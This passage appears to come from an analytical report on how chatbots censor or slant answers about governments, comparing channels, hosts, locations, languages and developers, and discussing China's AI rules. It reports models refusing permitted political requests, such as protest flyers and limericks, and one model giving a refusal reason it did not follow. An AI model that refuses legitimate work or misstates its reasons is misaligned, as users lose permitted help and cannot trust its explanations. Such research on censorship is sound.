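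Claude's figures are doubtful because Claude agreed with the human raters on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which the same group had trained to detect cautious or evasive answers, labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated and 26% of its API answers. The pattern was reversed for Gemini, with 78% of website answers and 89% of API answers labelled as moderated.

Answer length may explain the classifier's results. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's averaged 1,746 and 2,333. For both chatbots, the classifier flagged the longer set of answers more often, perhaps because a long answer has more room for caveats. Length wouldn't explain Claude's results for Gemini, because Claude detected more moderation in the shorter set.

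The evidence that the two channels gave different answers is much stronger than the evidence that one was more restrictive. The difference could come from the website's hidden prompt, its settings or the version of the model. It could also come from the researchers' own instruction, which they gave as a system prompt on the API but as part of the user's message on the website. The researchers acknowledge that they had no harmless statements as controls, so they can't say whether the channels differ just as much on harmless topics.

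### Is the API the bare model?

For a model with published weights, an auditor can compare the API with a private copy. The same research group did this with DeepSeek V3 as part of a much larger study of 15 models, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes "hard moderation", a complete refusal, from "soft moderation", which includes evasion, heavy disclaimers and false information.

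Soft moderation appeared in 26.8% of the API's answers and 23.2% of those from the copy on the group's own server. Refusals were rare in both, at 3.5% and 4%. Differences this small could come from temperature settings alone. The paper's abstract and conclusion say the copy on the group's server was moderated more, but the detailed results show the reverse.

But on statements about religion in China, the rates were about 41% through the API and 24% on the private copy. This gap looks more like the result of an unpublished change to the model or a filter, such as the one behind the API's "Content Exists Risk" errors, than of a general difference in settings. There is no obvious reason why a general difference would mainly affect a topic that Chinese regulators care about.

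This evidence doesn't settle the matter. Lipphardt and colleagues asked each statement only once, and they drew part of each set at random, so the two channels may not have received the same statements. They also accessed the API model under the name "deepseek-chat", which doesn't identify a specific version. Still, anyone who wants to describe DeepSeek's weights should test them directly, because API results may reflect something besides the weights.

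The private copy also showed some slant. Chinese models running on the group's own server moderated 36% of the statements about China, compared with 22% for the other models there. One of them, Qwen 3, generated the claim that Xinjiang had never set up re-education camps. The company's filter was absent, so the denial came from the model itself.

### The same weights on somebody else's server

Early in 2025, many people hoped that running DeepSeek outside China would remove its censorship. Soon after DeepSeek released V3, the newsletter Interconnected tested this informally by asking DeepSeek and Qwen two questions, one about politically significant events in China in 1989 and one about whether Xi Jinping is a good president.

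When run on a laptop, DeepSeek and Qwen both answered a question about 1989 and one about Xi. On their own sites, DeepSeek declined both questions, while Qwen answered the one about 1989 and returned an error on the one about Xi. On Nebius, a hosting company with data centres in Finland and France, Qwen answered both questions. DeepSeek refused the one about 1989 there and answered the one about Xi in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency.

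The author concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud, not in the model. The errors on Qwen's site support that, but DeepSeek's refusal on Nebius doesn't, because DeepSeek doesn't operate Nebius's servers. Either Nebius added its own rule, which seems unlikely for a European company, or the refusal came from the model's weights.

The laptop result is weaker than it looks, because that copy was DeepSeek-V2, an older model. It was probably the small "Lite" version as well. The author describes Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, as by far the largest of the three models on the laptop, whereas the full V2 has 236 billion. The newsletter doesn't state which version Nebius was running. The test may therefore have compared an old, small model with a new, large one, and it asked each question only once. (The author, who was minding a newborn at the time, didn't claim it was systematic.)

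Later research gave more attention to slant in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) investigates "local censorship" in DeepSeek's R1, its subtitle's term for censorship in the model itself. The tests of small models described earlier also suggest that slant can come from the weights, since those models ran without a company filter.

Moving a model to another host removes the developer's filter but not the effects of its training. A better hosting test would use the same version and compression everywhere, repeat each question many times and include controls. If the private copy answered freely and only one host refused, the auditor would have good reason to examine that host's own rules.

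### Does it matter where the user is?

"Country" can mean the country a question is about, the one the user connects from, or the one where the user registered an account. Audits often fail to distinguish these. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) concerns the country a question is about. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) summarises the Board's finding as censorship of criticism of governments that restrict free expression. The Board sent every prompt from Australia, so the user's location can't explain that result. For the same reason, the result doesn't show what users in those countries would see.

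Some companies run separate editions for different markets. ByteDance offers Doubao in China and has used the name Cici for its chatbot abroad. The two may differ in model, prompt and filter, so comparing them means comparing two products. OpenAI's plan for a special version of ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates would raise the same difficulty.

Within one edition of a chatbot, the account a user registers may affect the answers more than where the user connects from. Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese chatbots commonly send a code to the user's phone at registration, and that some accept only mainland numbers, which are tied to an identity card. A company can use the number to decide which users to censor. In 2016, Ruan and colleagues found that Tencent's messaging app WeChat filtered keywords only for users who had registered with a mainland Chinese number, even if they later linked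 a foreign one. A researcher who connected from Beijing with an account registered to a Canadian number would have seen no filtering.

To separate these effects, an auditor needs at least two accounts, one registered in each country, and should use both accounts from each country. The language and wording must stay the same throughout. The company is probably using the network address if the answers change with the connection, and the registration details if they change with the account. Web search should be off, since search results often depend on location even when nobody has set a political rule.

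No published test discussed here does all of this. Ablove and colleagues came closest for Chinese websites. In February 2025, they tried all five services over public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The filters on questions behaved the same in all three places, and the services had the same structure. This is decent evidence against special rules for, say, Taiwan. But they report no test from mainland China, where a difference would be most likely.

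Lipphardt and colleagues ran a far larger study across multiple countries. They reached eight models' APIs through VPNs, which route a connection through a computer in another country. They sent the statements in every test language from up to 12 countries, to keep language separate from location. Models moderated 33.0% of answers to requests sent through Russia, the highest rate, against an average of 29.8%. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that regulation, culture or infrastructure may be responsible.

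Russia's high moderation rate more likely reflects which models were available there than any effect of location. Companies block some countries, so the study couldn't test the same models everywhere. Only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 responded to prompts from Russia. Claude had the highest moderation rate of all 15 models in the study (38.4%), while GPT-4.1, which was unavailable in Russia, had the lowest (20.6%). The average for the three models available in Russia would be high even if location had no effect on their answers. Russia's rate was significantly higher than every other country's except Cuba's and Iran's, where only DeepSeek responded.

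Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when accessed from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. It's hard to think of a policy that would make Google moderate German politics more in India than in Germany.

Chance may account for much of the difference. For each topic, Lipphardt and colleagues used ten fixed statements plus up to ten random ones, so India and Brazil may have received different statements about German politics. Their significance test also seems to treat every answer as independent, although many responded to translations of the same statement. They also chose this example from a great many combinations of model, topic and country. Repeating the same 20 statements several times from each country would show whether the difference is real.

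The group also told one model, Qwen 2.5, where the user was, and found no significant difference in moderation. A private copy doesn't receive the user's network address, so this tests whether the weights respond to a stated location. Other models' weights might still do so, but the result suggests that any location rules may be more likely to be in the software around the model than in its weights.

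Western chatbots can have limits tied to particular countries and events. In 2024, for instance, Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in countries that were due to vote. Such a rule could depend on which election the question is about or on where the user is. Testers could find out which by asking about the same election from two countries, and could use a question about an election in a country with no vote that year as a control.

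For many people, the largest difference between countries is which chatbots they can use. Search Engine Journal's *Lost In Translation* notes that ChatGPT and Gemini aren't accessible in China, and that Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude there or in Russia or Iran. A consistency check can't measure this difference because it needs an answer from each country it compares.

The evidence on location is thin. It gives no good reason to think location alone explains the large differences found between languages, but it doesn't rule out separate rules for users inside mainland China.

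### From a difference to the part that caused it

If answers differ between channels in a well-controlled comparison, the difference narrows down which part of the system is responsible, and often who controls that part. If an answer reaches the browser and then disappears, the operator's filter removed it. If a private copy gives a slanted answer, the slant is in the weights, which the developer made, although it may have come from the training text. If one host refuses a question that other hosts answer with identical weights, the host is the most likely cause.

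The company that runs a chatbot may not be the one that developed its model. Anyone can build an app on DeepSeek's published weights and add a filter, and a user who sees the DeepSeek name may blame DeepSeek for that filter. Auditors should record who runs each service as well as which model the operator says it uses.

Comparing refusal rates might also show how much each channel adds. Suppose a model refuses 20% of sensitive questions on a private copy, 35% through the API and 60% on the website. If the model version is the same in all three, something on the API appears to add 15 percentage points and something on the website another 25.

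But these steps don't measure how often each part would refuse on its own. A question that the website's filter stops never reaches the model, so refusals the model would have made are counted as the filter's. If the filter stopped 60% of questions, including every one that the model would have refused, the website's refusal rate would be 60% whether the model's own rate was 20% or zero. Removing the filter would lower the rate to 20% in the first case and to zero in the second, and an auditor with access only to the website couldn't tell which to expect.

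## Why do American chatbots also answer differently in Chinese?

China's internet regulator doesn't oversee OpenAI or Anthropic, yet their models also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that when researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered in English that China generally isn't considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy.

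Waight, Yang and colleagues, the researchers behind that example, think the difference comes from the training text. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), they argue that governments already influence commercial models by controlling what their countries' media publish. Developers collect that material along with the rest of the web. The paper tests the steps of this argument in six studies.

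### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They looked for wording from these articles in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models.

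They scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences the two shared, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86% involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was higher for documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, at about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

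Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who excluded every official Chinese site would probably still collect most of them. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart describes "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages".

Princeton SPIA also repeats the paper's comparison that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in the collection as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure counts any page that shares wording with state media, but counts Wikipedia text only on pages Wikipedia hosts. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, state-coordinated text was still about 12 times as common.

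OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state media in the models' output. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed the other phrases.

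Ten words are hard to guess, so the models had probably seen much of this wording in training. But the test counted a completion if changing fewer than 40% of its characters would produce the original. Official Chinese prose is so formulaic that a model might sometimes come that close by imitating its style. The test also can't show whether the phrases affected the models' answers to political questions.

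### What the Llama experiment can show

To measure such an effect, Waight and colleagues had to change a model's training text. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text, and trained separate copies of it further on different text. One copy received scripted news. Another received unscripted articles from China's state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. A third received general Chinese web text with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media. Each copy then had the same brief post-training, mostly in English.

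The researchers asked the copies 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a baseline Llama, which had received the post-training but no extra Chinese text. After 6,400 training examples, the copy trained on scripted news gave the answer more favourable to China almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction.

The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how much the training text could matter. The baseline model and the copy trained on general web text both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news also answered no, and added that "China is a democratic country".

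This experiment can establish cause and effect because the researchers decided what each copy learned. All the copies started with the same weights and had the same amount of extra training, the same post-training and the same questions. The extra text was the only planned difference, so it is the best explanation for the different answers. The researchers matched scripted and unscripted articles only approximately, so some differences in subject may remain. The published error bars also reflect variation between questions, not between training runs. But repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, so a fluke is unlikely.

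It is harder to say how far the result applies to ChatGPT. Commercial developers train much larger models on far more text, in which state media is mixed with everything else. In the experiment, the state media came near the end of training, and a model tends to retain recent material better. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

The scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese, but English answers changed slightly too. English answers are therefore an imperfect baseline. If state media has also made a model's English answers slightly more favourable, the language gap understates state media's total effect.

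### The same questions to commercial models

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain its models without state media in the training data, so the next two studies changed only the language of the question. In November 2023, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then picked the more favourable answer in each pair, without knowing which had originally been in Chinese.

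They picked the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China, but only 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. This control suggests that GPT-3.5 isn't simply more favorable to every government when it writes in Chinese.

But an average near 50% can hide large differences. The paper's supplement shows that the control questions tended to split into two groups, with most raters preferring the Chinese answer in one and the English answer in the other. Language still changed the answers about other countries, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

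The researchers then tested more models, using LLMs to judge the answers. On China, the judges preferred the Chinese answer 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. One might expect this if they had learned from Chinese state media, which covers both governments favourably.

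The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real users, in case the researchers' own questions were unrepresentative. It used 822 messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Again, every model tested was more favourable in Chinese. In almost half of a sample of 98 Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay. Slanted answers may therefore reach people who have never asked a chatbot about politics.

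These audits are also experiments, but the researchers varied only the language of the question. The results show that asking in Chinese changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason, because the researchers had no control over what the models had learned. The difference could also arise because Chinese writers think better of their government than foreigners do, even when the state isn't telling them what to write, or because developers train models differently in Chinese.

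The audits also measured favourability rather than factual slant, since many of the questions asked for a judgement, such as whether Xi is a good leader.

### Does the gap follow press freedom?

If state media causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should also show one. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Denmark. They excluded languages like Spanish and Arabic because no single government controls most of the media in those languages. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country in its own language and in English, then compared the gaps with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

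The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models were sometimes more critical of the government in the local language.

This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark in other ways. Turkmen and Tajik, for example, have little web text, so models may handle them worse. The researchers addressed part of this problem by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern didn't appear for those two countries, so the models weren't just more positive about all governments in those languages. But the test can't distinguish articles that a government scripted from the cautious writing of people who are afraid to criticise it.

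Official sources can also affect a model's answers without spreading propaganda. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, which differ between countries, researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way. Such differences between languages may even be useful, since a parent who asks in Danish probably wants the Danish schedule.

Waight and colleagues argue that the influence of state media best explains the results of their six studies together, though they don't regard any single study as decisive. Their two collections cover only some of what the Chinese state does to its media, and nobody has a version of GPT-4o that never learned from state media to compare with the real one. Their case therefore depends on the Llama experiment to show that the mechanism works, and on the audits to show that commercial models behave consistently with it.

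### The replication on 2026 models

The commercial models in the paper are now obsolete, so its authors repeated three of the studies with newer models and published the results online. *Model Audit* repeats the comparison of Chinese and English answers with nine models: GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

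Co-author Solomon Messing, who built the site, reports a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) across 38 countries between press freedom and how far answers in the local language favour the government. The newer models also complete far more of the state phrases. But they complete more of the ordinary web phrases too, so larger models may simply memorise more of everything, and the increase doesn't show that developers now use more state media.

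Messing also writes that newer models tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese, but the scoring has changed since the original study. The replication leaves out refused questions, so a model that refuses more often in Chinese avoids many comparisons its Chinese answers would have lost, which raises its score. The replication also uses six judges instead of one per model. So the direction of the gap is well supported, but its growth is less certain. The same team did both studies, so the replication isn't independent confirmation.

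DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap was small (0.59) because its English answers were already strongly favourable to the government. They used the official slogan "whole-process people's democracy" to describe China's political system and called its legal system "fundamentally fair and just".

The replication also compared the nine models with each other in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Its odds of winning a comparison were about 40 times those of the average model, so it would give the more favourable answer than an average model about 98% of the time (40 divided by 41). In the original paper, the judge similarly found an older model, DeepSeek R1, more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts.

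### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Comparing answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese is another way to test the training-text explanation, because most Simplified Chinese text comes from mainland sources, which the state censors. The written language is otherwise similar, so a model's general ability in Chinese should matter less than in a comparison with English. Developers are also unlikely to have written separate safety rules for each script.

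A 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, cited by Noels and colleagues, found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese. This difference fits well with censored training text and is hard to explain by general caution in Chinese. As in Ko's test, though, the script may also have suggested where the user lives.

Conversely, a small difference between answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese wouldn't rule out an effect of state media. In the Llama experiment, extra training on scripted news in Simplified Chinese strongly affected answers in Traditional Chinese, because the scripts share many characters. This may be one reason Ozerov found only slightly more pro-China answers in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese.

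### Could it be stricter safety training?

Developers might train their models to be more careful in some languages than in others, perhaps without meaning to. Noels and colleagues asked models about 2,371 political figures and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in the other official UN languages. Some of those refusals may have been harmless, because the researchers also counted an answer as a refusal when the model said it didn't know the person.

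The highest refusal rates often appeared in languages where a political motive seems unlikely. Mistral's model refused most often in Arabic, and so did the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has no obvious reason to withhold more political information from Arabic speakers than from Chinese speakers. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, which looks more like a policy for their home audience. Even so, Noels and colleagues note that it is often impossible to tell whether such behaviour is intentional, and they use the word "censorship" without assuming that it is.

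More refusals in Chinese can't easily explain the favourable answers that Waight and colleagues found. In their original audits, a refusal was usually judged less favourable than the answer it was compared with, so extra refusals in Chinese would have lowered the Chinese score. In the replication, the gap remained after the researchers removed refusals. Stricter training could still make a model hedge more in Chinese without refusing, as ChatGPT did when asked about democracy.

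Less safety training in Chinese could have a similar effect. When Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples for their Llama models into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news became smaller. A company that does most of its post-training in English may therefore leave more of the original slant in its model's Chinese answers. Part of the gap would then come from neglect, which a company can fix, rather than from deliberate insertion.

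### Could it be commercial caution?

A company might also want its models to avoid offending powerful governments or getting users into trouble. In July 2026, the Oversight Board published evidence that American models are more careful about some governments than others, even in English. The Board's prompts, each repeated five times, included requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks about political leaders and institutions. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities.

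The average hides large differences between models, as these eight show.

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Language can't explain these differences, because the Board used only English. The models also refused more often for restrictive countries only on some kinds of political requests. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions about governments and leaders, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries.

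In some refusals, the models cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, refused to write a flyer criticising Thailand's king and cited the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult him. In others, the model cited a general rule that it didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and once claimed that it couldn't criticise "any other political leader" in a protest context, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board points out that such explanations aren't reliable evidence of why a model refused.

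The results for Taiwan suggest that something besides Chinese censorship is involved. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive countries. It refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Lai Ching-te. Beijing detests Lai, so a model that had absorbed Beijing's preferences should have readily criticised him. The refusals might well come from training to be careful around tense political situations.

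Other details also suggest that the models were being cautious. They refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get someone arrested. When they advised against joining protests in restrictive countries, they often cited the danger to the user and seldom praised the government.

The Board couldn't determine the cause. According to ABC News, it suggested that models might have absorbed biases from their training data, and that companies might have weighed risks and liabilities. If a company did train its model to refuse to criticize certain governments because of such risks, this would count as deliberate insertion, even if the aim was to protect users. But no document or statement from a company shows that this happened. The Board also compared only ten countries, so its results can't separate the effect of speech laws from that of other differences between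 countries such as Saudi Arabia and Chile.

Caution is a serious alternative to the training-text explanation. If a model is reluctant to criticise repressive governments, and more so in Chinese than in English, its Chinese answers would look more favourable to China, Russia and North Korea but not to Britain or the United States. Waight and colleagues found roughly this pattern. If models were also more cautious in the languages of other repressive countries, the gap between languages would vary with press freedom too.

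An auditor could help separate the two explanations by comparing the wording of answers in both languages. Caution should produce hedging and vague answers, whereas state media in the training text should also produce confident praise and official slogans. For now, the training-text explanation has better support because the Llama experiment produced the effect directly, in models that had no special caution training in Chinese. Caution probably contributes in the commercial models, but nobody has measured how much.

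### A gap without a known insertion

A language gap can therefore arise even if the developer has taken no known step to create it. The propaganda was deliberate, but the developer may not have intended the resulting slant. According to ABC News, Waight and colleagues also found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they warn in their paper that governments now have a reason to try.

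The word "known" matters because American companies disclose little about their training data and post-training. A company could also close the gap between its chatbot's answers in the two languages without removing the slant, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers it. The answers would then agree, but the model would still have learned from the same state media.

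The same mechanism can affect Chinese models, whose developers train them on much of the same Chinese-language web text. If DeepSeek or Qwen is more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, that difference alone is weak evidence that the slant was inserted deliberately, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI also lean towards Beijing more in Chinese.

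## Does the developer's country explain more than the language?

An auditor can find out what Chinese developers do differently by keeping the language the same and changing the developer. Pan and Xu did this in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026.

They put their 145 questions to four Chinese models and five American ones. They tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the other seven in 2023. The table shows the results for questions in Simplified Chinese.

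| Model | Developer's country | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | US | 2.8% | not scored |
| GPT-4 | US | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1% | not scored |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 8% |

The difference in refusals is very large, and the age of the models doesn't explain it, since DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from the same period. The American models' refusal rates of a few per cent may include some false positives, because the keyword search can overcount refusals and the highest of these rates belongs to a version of Llama 2 modified to refuse less.

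An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts, so this column combines omissions and false statements. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot clearly did worse than the American models. BaiChuan looks accurate partly because it answered so few questions. If the rates are shares of all responses, as the published regression suggests, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate, compared with about 35% of DeepSeek's. The scoring method agreed with human judgements only 83% of the time, so small differences in this column mean little.

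Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. When Pan and Xu asked about Wei Jingsheng, a well-known democracy activist, a Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China" that he was one. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that said the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The rest were invented, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

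BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, government policies or historical events. The other Chinese models showed a similar pattern.

### Testing the other explanations

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese companies restrict political answers to comply with government rules. To test this, they look for patterns that other explanations would predict.

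One alternative is that the models learned from Chinese text that censors had already shaped. If this were the whole cause, the language of the question should matter most. The models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. (This comparison covers only three of the Chinese models, because Pan and Xu asked Ernie Bot questions only in Chinese.)

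This reasoning assumes that Chinese training text mainly affects Chinese answers. It may also affect English ones, as scripted Chinese news did slightly in the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues. Chinese developers may choose different English training text than American developers do, for instance by leaving out websites that criticise the Communist Party. Post-training also carries across languages, so a model that learns to refuse a topic in Chinese may refuse it in English. A small difference between a model's Chinese and English answers could therefore have several causes, not all of them deliberate.

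Censored training text alone wouldn't usually produce so many refusals, which suggests that post-training or a service filter contributed. Pan and Xu used the companies' APIs, so their results can't distinguish between the two.

Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers have fewer resources or serve customers with different tastes. If so, Chinese and American models should also differ on harmless topics, but the difference in refusals was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions.

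Answer length follows a similar pattern. According to Pan and Xu's supplement, DeepSeek's answers, excluding refusals, averaged about 590 Chinese characters on the less sensitive questions and about 405 on the full set, a drop of 31%. GPT-4o's average fell by 12% and ChatGLM's by 2%. These comparisons within each model are more informative than the overall finding that Chinese models write shorter answers, which is due in large part to GPT-4o's unusually long answers.

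But the less sensitive questions don't rule out censored training text as an explanation. Pan and Xu screened them using Baidu's censored search engine, so the Chinese web covers these topics fairly well. A model trained on that web should do better on these questions than on the sensitive ones, even if its developer never restricted anything.

Pan and Xu also consider timing. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. They call this pattern suggestive, but note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain it instead. Their caution is supported by GLM-4-9B, which the same developer released in 2024, after the rules took effect, and which gave mostly accurate Chinese answers in the small-model tests described earlier. ChatGLM's low refusal rate may therefore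 reflect its developer more than its release date.

The sample of developers is also small. Pan and Xu asked many questions, but their models originated with only four Chinese developers and two American ones (OpenAI and Meta). If nationality had no effect on refusals, the four Chinese developers would still have the four highest refusal rates one time in 15. Later audits of other Chinese models make chance an unlikely explanation. Still, refusal rates among the Chinese models range from 10% to 60%, so a developer's country is only a rough guide to how its model behaves.

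Pan and Xu write that their study is "observational and cross-sectional" and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. They conclude that regulation may be an important factor and that training text and engineering choices may also contribute.

Their main result also concerns refusals, and language may matter more for favourability. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) compares how four leading models rate world leaders. DeepSeek favoured Western leaders, but it rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in Simplified Chinese. Both the developer and the language therefore made a difference to these ratings.

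### What the Chinese rules require

Separate evidence that Chinese developers have a legal duty to restrict political content comes mainly from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The content it prohibits includes anything that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. An accurate account of the camps in Xinjiang could plausibly violate more than one of these prohibitions.

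Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. According to CEIAS, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

A national standard gives companies more detailed instructions. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its thresholds include the following.

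| Subject | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Questions for testing the model's answers | At least 2,000, covering 31 types of risk |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with no more than 5% refused |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Sources of training text | None in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" |

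These are minimums, and the Wall Street Journal's 2024 reporting suggests that companies prepare far more test questions.

The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a company can't meet it just by adding a filter to an unrestricted model. The standard suggests using the test questions to improve the model, which would put the restrictions into its weights. Companies must also filter all training text before using it. Slant that seems to come from training text may therefore be partly deliberate.

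This version of the standard advises that test questions cover every language the service supports. A developer that follows this advice would restrict its model in English as well as Chinese, which would tend to narrow the language gap. The version is too recent to explain Pan and Xu's 2023 results, but it matters for audits of newer models.

The limit on unnecessary refusals means a company can't pass by refusing everything about Chinese politics, because the questions a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". This may encourage companies to train their models to give answers that officials will accept, which might help explain why some recent Chinese models rarely refuse and repeat the official line instead.

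It is less clear how strictly companies follow the standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes it as recommended rather than mandatory, and the 95% and 5% thresholds appear only in an appendix "for reference". But its introduction says it supports registration and testing, so a company seeking approval has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it, so they know what it contains. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that companies rushing to release new models may not heed such standards.

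There is some direct evidence of enforcement. The internet regulator ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" from April to July 2025. According to its public report, which Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages, and other companies, including 360, improved the software they use to block "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Pan and Xu also cite the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on audits in which the regulator's teams checked how models responded to politically sensitive questions.

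### From a duty to a particular answer

The rules require companies serving the Chinese public to restrict some political content, and the campaign report shows that some of them acted. Neither shows why a particular chatbot gave a particular answer. The published rules describe broad categories of risk, and the companies' keyword lists and test questions are mostly secret. An outsider can't look up whether a model had to refuse a question about Tank Man, the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989.

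BaiChuan had the highest refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study, and the regulator later named it in the report on the 2025 campaign. The campaign can't explain those refusals, because Pan and Xu tested BaiChuan in 2023, about two years before it began. The 2023 Measures might explain them.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes companies that develop AI without offering it to that public. Pan and Xu overstate this scope when they write that the Measures require approval of all Chinese models before release. A DeepSeek user in Berlin may meet restrictions that the Measures don't require for users abroad. One likely reason is that the company trains a single model for users in China and abroad.

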